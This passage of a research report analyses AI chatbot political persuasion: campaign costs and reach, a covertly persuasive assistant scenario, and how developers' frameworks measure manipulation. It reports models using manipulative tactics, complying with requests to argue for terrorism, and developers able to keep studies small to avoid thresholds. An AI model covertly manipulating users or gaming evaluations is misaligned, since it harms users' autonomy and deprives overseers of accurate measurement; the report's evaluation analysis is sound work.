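Chen and colleagues measured how much it costs to get people to talk with a chatbot. They first spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. In a second campaign, they offered people $1 to take part. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific and compared all three methods with non-skippable video advertisements on YouTube.

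To estimate the cost per persuaded voter, they assumed that a chatbot would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained at the follow-up to their first survey experiment. At that rate, gaining one extra supporter would take 20 conversations.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
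| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video advertisement mainly because the calculation reduces only the video's effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

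If a share *d* of the video's 5-point effect survives, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × *d*), or $1 ÷ *d*. At the median answer of 14%, this is about $7. The video is cheaper than every chatbot option if *d* exceeds about 2%.

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledge that the chatbot's full effect may not carry over, because people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific. Using the lowest answer and assuming the full effect carries over both make chatbots look more dangerous. These assumptions therefore strengthen the paper's conclusion that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but the dollar figures are a poor guide to which method is cheaper.

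Scale was the other obstacle. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that if the same share of 130 million American adults responded, the gain would be 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. The two methods would therefore gain similar numbers of votes per hundred people reached, about 0.04 on Meta and 0.05 on YouTube.

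Newer models are better at persuading people once a conversation has started. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that current chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not increase the number of people who click on the advertisement leading to it.

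### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, one of the *Levers* researchers, generalizes from this in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He argues that the number of people who receive a message varies far more than its effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

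The *Levers* results fit this pattern. Even the conversations selected for maximum persuasion moved people only 1.7 times as far as the average conversation, so a persuader with an average chatbot and twice the audience would have more total impact than one with the most persuasive chatbot.

Persuasiveness still matters, because a message with a negligible effect changes very little however many people it reaches. The argument also concerns differences between typical cases, and a future model could be far more persuasive than any in today's range. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects attention to remain a bottleneck and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. People's attitudes to AI campaigning may make their attention even harder to get. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe both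 a "persuasion" and an "AI" penalty in how Americans and Britons judge such outreach, and people who dislike it may be less likely to reply.

### An estimate for campaign texts

Figures from campaigns that used AI to text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections allow a rough calculation of the average effect. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations. The firm's own figures imply that about 1.2% of texts led to a conversation.

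Assume that each text went to a different person and that each conversation moved opinion by 10 points, slightly more than the average in the *Levers* experiments. The average effect on everyone texted is

$$\frac{35{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000} \times 10 \approx 0.12 \text{ points}$$

If 40% of the effect lasts a month, about 0.05 points remain. The 10 points are an assumption, not a measurement of what Vector's chatbots achieved.

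The result depends on what the firm counted. If it texted each person three times, it reached 1 million people, 3.5% of them had a conversation, and the average immediate effect across everyone texted is 0.35 points. If many conversations were only a single reply, 10 points per conversation is far too high. But Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, much longer than the nine-minute conversations in Britain. Another campaign, for a West Virginia congressional candidate, reported about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

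Who replies also matters, since supporters have little room to move and opponents may reply only to complain.

The effect on votes looks similarly small. If each conversation shifted vote choice by 2 percentage points, about as much as in the US presidential experiment, 35,000 conversations would add 700 votes among 3 million people. That could decide a very close local race, but only if most of the conversations took place in that district.

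Tadepalli uses the midterms to argue that AI's success in experiments does not carry over to real politics. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But an average shift of a tenth of a point would be undetectable given a polling error that large, even if every chatbot conversation worked as well as in the laboratory. The advertisements are also a different medium from conversation. The election results are consistent with a severe limit on exposure, but they don't measure how persuasive chatbots are to the people who reply.

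### How the limit could disappear

A campaign has to persuade strangers to start a conversation, whereas users of a popular assistant already start conversations with it every day. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six leading chatbots in March 2025. If 100 million people used a covertly persuasive assistant and it changed the answers of 1% of them, the effect in Kalla's experiment, 1 million people would change their answers. A tiny effect per person could therefore change far more people's answers than a texting campaign does.

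The real number would probably be smaller. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas many users would already agree with a company promoting one side of an issue. Journalists and researchers would also have many conversations in which to discover deliberate bias on this scale. Still, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about writing assistants, since one biased model used by many people could shift opinion across a population.

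Ordinary use already exposes people to slight political slants. In an audit reported on CITP Blog, 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit did not measure whether the answers changed users' opinions, but a slant toward what people already believe is more likely to reinforce their views than to change them.

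Companion apps could remove another part of the limit. Their users return often and may come to trust them, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people form such attachments. Some evidence suggests that regular use changes what people want from AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers instructed people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The conversations shifted people's preferences about seeking support from AI, even when they had not chosen that support. The trial did not test whether such users would follow the chatbot's political advice.

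A companion app could also raise a subject itself, which Kalla's covert chatbot did not do. That would solve the problem of low dose, but it would make the persuasion easier to notice, and annoyed users can leave. An experiment could randomly vary how often the chatbot brings up a policy and record both users' attitudes and how long they keep using the app.

Average effects on the public matter least when a persuader needs only a few people. Someone trying to influence a 15-member committee might need to change only one vote, and could spend thousands of dollars to get that member's attention. The 10-point effects found in surveys may not apply to that member, who probably knows the subject well and has advisers to consult. An experiment on thousands of ordinary adults cannot show whether the effects carry over, and there are too few committee members to run the same experiment on them.

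## What the measurements imply for belief-change thresholds

A capability threshold for persuasion requires a developer to add safeguards or withhold the model once it can influence people to a certain degree. To apply the threshold, someone has to choose among many possible measurements. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union have all written rules that cover persuasion or manipulation, but none of them sets a numerical threshold for either.

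### What the rules ask developers to measure

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion among the four risks in its first Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The company graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

| Level | What the model's content can do | Consequence, if safeguards do not lower the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | OpenAI may release the model |
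| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical | Get "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest" | OpenAI must stop developing the model |

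Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work. The main concern was that a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. OpenAI compared a model rated Medium to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

Medium is the easiest level to test, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk with an AI or with an ordinary person. The 2026 contest did this, and the AI won by 8.2 points, so current models are at least Medium. High is much harder to test. A national leader's influence comes from an audience, an organization and a reputation as well as arguments, and researchers can't assign such a leader to half a country. Champion debaters and professional canvassers presumably fall between Medium and High, where OpenAI defined no level. A model that beats them could therefore be classified as Medium, which would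 allow its sale, or as High, which would keep it in the laboratory.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

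OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Measurability would be a weak reason now that experiments have tested tens of thousands of people. Persuasion more likely fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because most changes of opinion fade and corrections can reverse some of them, though people cannot take back votes they have already cast.

In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, criticizes OpenAI's framework as a whole and urges the company to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to notify authorities when a model crosses one. The framework no longer has a threshold for persuasion. The measures that replaced it restrict what customers do with a model, but they do not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

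Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction, adding a level for harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI's change. In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), the company still calls the level exploratory. Each phrase of the level's definition would require a different measurement.

| Phrase in the definition | What a test would have to measure | What DeepMind's published experiments measured |
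|---|---|---|
| "systematically" | Effects that recur across people, topics and occasions | Three topics in three countries |
| "substantially" | A change above some minimum size | Odds ratios relative to people who read cards |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Both kinds of outcome | Ratings, petitions and small payments |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Decisions with serious consequences | Hypothetical investments and invented supplements |
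| "over the course of interactions" | The total influence of all the conversations | One conversation |
| "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How many people the model would harm, and how badly, compared with a world without generative AI | Nothing directly |

If a model reaches the level, DeepMind must add safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. In deciding whether to release a model, it may also consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. A model that adds a great deal of harm compared with a world without generative AI could therefore add little compared with what is already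 on the market.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, and covers influence over large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Each company that signs sets its own measurable risk levels. One developer's framework, posted online by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risks. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and classes it as a dual-use capability alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

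The European wording would require two kinds of evidence. An average effect says something about a large population, but a decision-maker is one person.

### How DeepMind turns a study into an alert

DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level so that it can act before a model reaches that level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model built before the next scheduled test will reach the capability level. If a model crosses the threshold, DeepMind investigates further and plans a response. It may respond by resetting the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability level.

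Google DeepMind has already used this process in cybersecurity. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic, each a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the level. An equivalent second test for manipulation would presumably involve more serious decisions, where ethical limits on experiments begin to apply.

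The human study behind Gemini 3 Pro's manipulation result had 610 British participants. Of these, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read flashcards. The researchers measured changes in belief and willingness to donate or sign a petition, calculated odds ratios, and compared the results with the alert thresholds. AI beat the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ detectably from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert thresholds.

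Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The card does not give the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how close 3.6 came to it. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported only that the model's "overall efficacy" was below the threshold, without giving an odds ratio.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the report by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary of the thresholds that DeepMind could not rule out the model approaching. These thresholds concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight, but not manipulation.

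Publishing the alert threshold would help, but odds ratios are an unstable basis for a threshold because they depend on how persuasive the flashcards are. In DeepMind's finance experiments, the manipulative model's odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.8. If the finance cards had been as persuasive as the health cards, the same AI performance would have given a ratio of 0.7.

Another problem with taking the maximum ratio is that the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a study of 610 people estimates a model's odds ratio on six measures, and the true ratio is 2.5 on each. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.2. A company that added more measures would get a higher maximum from the same model.

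In DeepMind's larger set of experiments, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio for a belief measure was 4.8, in finance. The topics, countries and sample sizes differed between the studies, so the two maximums do not contradict each other. But the choice of study matters for an alert threshold of 4, because the same model would have triggered an alert in these experiments and not in the other study.

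Outsiders can do little to check these judgments. Independent testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, but they were looking for harmful replies rather than effects on people. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the 2026 version an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. thezvi argues, about all the large laboratories, that such overall judgments work if a company has a strong safety culture but fail completely if it wants only to look safe.

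### A 10-point line

A rule could require safeguards for any model that moves opinion by 10 points or more. The contest with human persuaders produced five numbers that can be compared with that threshold.

| What the AI's result is compared with | AI's advantage (points) | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat, right after the conversation | 12.9 | Yes |
| Random laypeople | 8.2 | No |
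| Elite debaters | 4.6 | No |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 | No |
| Neutral chat, five to ten months later | 1.9 | No |

A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could cite any of the last four comparisons, a regulator who wanted them could cite the neutral chat, and both would be reporting the results correctly. Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement, since even the interval for laypeople, the closest of the four, ends at 9.7.

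The 12.9 and 1.9 figures are for the same people at two times, and include only those who returned for the follow-up. The other three figures come from separate comparisons with different participants, and one of those comparisons used an AI that the researchers had deliberately slowed down. The differences between the rows therefore partly reflect who took part and which version of the AI they used.

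The choice of participants can also determine whether an effect exceeds the threshold. The average effect in the *Levers* experiments was just below the threshold, but the effect among people who initially disagreed with the AI was well above it.

The right choice among these comparisons depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent, so the rule has to state that harm first.

### Why an average cannot show an effect on "almost anyone"

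OpenAI's Critical level was about effects on individuals, but most experiments report group averages. Suppose 48% of people who talk with a persuasive AI then support a policy, compared with 30% of a control group. The AI raised support by 18 percentage points, but the share of people it won over could be larger, because it may also have driven some supporters away.

At one extreme, the AI put nobody off. Out of every 100 people, 30 would have supported the policy anyway, and the AI won over 18 more. At the other extreme, it drove away all 30 of those supporters and won over 48 of the other 70 people. Both cases end with 48 supporters. If $p_T$ and $p_C$ are the shares who support the policy in the treatment and control groups, the share *m* that the AI moved toward support lies within these limits:

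$$\max(0,\ p_T - p_C)\ \le\ m\ \le\ \min(p_T,\ 1 - p_C)$$

Here the figure could be anywhere from 18% to 48%. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because it would reach 48% only if the chatbot drove away every existing supporter, which is unlikely, but we can't establish that from the two percentages alone. The belief-flip rates in DeepMind's policy experiments (49% with the manipulative model, 31% with the cards) give almost the same range, from 18% to 49%.

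Whatever the true figure, 52 of every 100 people in the first example did not support the policy after talking with the AI, so the conversation fell short of convincing nearly everyone. Showing that a model can convince nearly everyone would take a much more extreme result. If 97 of every 100 people in the treatment group ended up supporting the policy, the AI must have won over at least 67 of the 70 who would otherwise not have supported it. Even then, the finding would apply to only one policy and one sample, and people who change their minds about housing policy may not do so about their savings or their religion.

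"Almost anyone" is also ambiguous when there are several topics. Suppose a model persuades 48% of people on each of five topics. If they are the same people every time, the other 52% resist on all five. If being persuaded on one topic is independent of being persuaded on another, only 0.52⁵, or about 4%, resist on all five, and the model can convince almost anyone on at least one topic. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by giving each person a single topic. They would have to test the same people on several topics, with a randomly chosen mix of persuasive and neutral conversations.

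### Where to set a threshold

The simplest option is to set the threshold on the absolute change in belief compared with a neutral chat. This measure includes the full effect of the AI's arguments, and researchers can repeat it for each new model without recruiting human persuaders. But accurate information changes beliefs too. A chatbot that explains the evidence on smoking, or talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, might easily move people by 10 points, and a developer could stay under the threshold by making its model less informative.

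Testing only false claims would partly solve the problem of telling persuasion apart from good teaching. In the quiz with paid persuaders, good teaching can't explain Claude's lead in persuading people to choose wrong answers. However, many political questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, have no correct answer. A model can also mislead people with true statements if it chooses only those that support one side.

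A second candidate is the AI's advantage over expert humans. Societies have long dealt with skilled persuaders and have developed fraud laws, advertising rules and a general suspicion of salespeople. An AI that clearly exceeded the best humans might get past those defenses, and that risk would be new, as OpenAI requires. But this threshold would miss a model that persuades no better than an ordinary person but can hold a million conversations at once, the danger OpenAI described in 2023 when it compared a Medium model to a cheap workforce. The measured advantage also depends on the study's rules, such as whether the AI has to match human length and speed.

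Costly behavior is closer to actual harm than stated belief is, because people lose money when they send it, not when they rate an investment at 80 out of 100. But the measured effect depends heavily on which action is studied. In the first petition experiment, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points but donations by only 4.9% of the available bonus. A threshold of 10% would have caught the effect on signing and missed the effect on donations, and neither action had serious consequences.

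Some researchers would judge the method of persuasion instead of its effect. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish process harms from outcome harms. In Google DeepMind's summary of their work, process harms occur when an AI gets around a person's ability to reason, and outcome harms are the resulting damage, such as lost money or a weakened democracy. A threshold based on process would allow honest persuasion, however effective, and would count manipulation even when it fails, since the attempt can still wrong someone. Testing would also be inexpensive and put nobody at risk, because a second AI can play the user.

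*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, uses a related test and reports that many leading models complied with requests to argue for conspiracy theories or terrorism. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. Such compliance is good evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, but it does not show whether the arguments would persuade anyone.

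The same gap makes process thresholds less reliable warnings of danger. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but was not detectably better at changing minds. A process threshold might therefore block a model that manipulates ineffectively but pass one that misleads people with many confident, inaccurate claims.

Expected harm comes closest to what regulators ultimately care about. In its simplest form,

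$$H = N \times a \times h$$

where *N* is the number of people the AI reaches, *a* is the share who act because of it, and *h* is the average harm to each of them. Suppose a fraudulent chatbot persuades one person in 1,000 to send $5,000. If it reaches 100,000 people, it has 100 victims, who lose $500,000 in total. If it reaches 10 million, they lose $50 million, though the chatbot is no more persuasive than before. A threshold based on belief change would treat the two cases identically.

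DeepMind's definition is of this kind, and the company reports that its updated methods assess additional expected harm more directly than before. But nobody knows the inputs well. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The number of people reached also depends on decisions others make after the model is released, so a model could be below the threshold at release and above it a year later.

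Finally, a company could set no persuasion threshold for its models, as OpenAI now does. Harm depends on who uses a model and for what, and investigators can look for influence campaigns and close the accounts behind them. A threshold might also restrict the best models for everyone, since the ability to explain evidence clearly is useful to teachers as well as propagandists. But a company can see misuse only on its own service, and usually only after it has begun. People who download a model and run it themselves have no account to close. This approach also wouldn't stop a developer from tilting its own assistant toward a party or a product.

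Alerts and decisions to restrict a model can follow different rules. An alert only needs to prompt a closer look, so a cheap, repeatable measure such as opinion change compared with a neutral chat is good enough, even though good teaching will sometimes trigger it. Restricting a model has larger consequences, so that decision should be based on changes in people's behavior, the methods the model uses, and a range of estimates of how many people it would reach. DeepMind's two-step process could work this way if the company published the alert threshold and explained how it makes the second judgment.

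### What a usable threshold must specify

The phrase "substantially change beliefs and behavior" leaves eight choices open. The last column of the table below fills them in for a hypothetical alert threshold, to show how much detail two laboratories would need to reach the same verdict on the same model.

| Choice | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Instructions that change opinion most can be among the worst for signatures | Share of a bonus given to a real charity |
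| Population | British opinion moved 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who disagreed | A national sample, with opponents of the cause reported separately |
| Stakes | The largest bonus in the petition experiments was £4 | A £50 bonus |
| Comparator | The AI led laypeople by 8.2 points and coached debaters by 4.1 | A neutral chat with the same model |
| Delay | The AI's effect was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 months later | Immediately and after one month |
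| Dose | Eight weeks of covert remarks did a tenth as much as one open conversation | Three ten-minute conversations in a week |
| Elicitation effort | The most persuasive set of *Levers* conversations had an effect of 15.9 points | The best of 20 instructions, plus training for persuasion |
| Statistical uncertainty | The interval for the lead over laypeople ran from 6.7 to 9.7 | An alert unless the whole 95% interval is below the line |

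Elicitation effort is how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had trained specifically for misuse, without safeguards. Google DeepMind aims to give models additional tools and computing power. In the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, it acknowledges that its tests may not bring out everything a model can do.

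One reason may be that the instructions in the Gemini 3 Pro study listed manipulative tactics the model could use, although an instruction to use facts and evidence had worked best in the *Levers* experiments. A propagandist would use whatever worked best, so a test of the worst a model can do should include the factual approach.

Who benefits from a small study depends on the statistical rule. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, a model's true effect is 12 points, and the standard deviation of final ratings, after adjusting for initial ratings, is 15 points. If the developer must act only when the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, a study with 100 people in each group will miss this model about 85% of the time. The developer would have a reason to keep its studies small.

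If the developer must act unless the whole interval is *below* the line, it has a reason to run a large study. It would need about 880 people per group to have an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true effect is 8 points. Google DeepMind already applies a similar principle when it treats a model as having reached a capability level if the evidence cannot rule that out. Alert thresholds for manipulation could work the same way.

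### Testing for serious harm without causing it

Safety thresholds concern severe harm, but researchers cannot ethically try to talk people out of cancer treatment or into giving away their savings. A DeepMind ethics committee of outside academics approved the Gemini 3 Pro study, in which participants risked little. Google DeepMind (2026) says it is exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher.

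Researchers who study biological weapons have a similar problem and use harmless substitutes. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on a trial by Panoplia Laboratories that measured how much language models, including an earlier Gemini, helped novices with laboratory work compared with the internet alone. A substitute is harder to find for persuasion because a person may resist a dangerous request far more strongly than a harmless one, while a laboratory technique is much the same whatever its purpose.

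Researchers could study serious decisions but have the AI argue only for the safer choice. It could encourage people who have put off a vaccination to book one, or urge people with high-interest debts to pay them down, while a control group discussed something else. This would show how far a conversation can change a decision with real consequences, and would do some good if it worked.

The result would still have to serve as an estimate of harmful persuasion, which may be easier or harder than beneficial persuasion. In the quiz, Claude's persuasion rate was about twice as high for right answers as for wrong ones. If the same ratio held for medical decisions, an AI that led 10% of hesitant people to get vaccinated might dissuade about 5% of willing people. The ratio comes from quiz questions worth small sums, so it is only a starting guess. Researchers could improve it by measuring persuasion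 in both directions on harmless choices, such as which of two equally good savings accounts to open, then checking whether the ratio changes as the amount of money rises.
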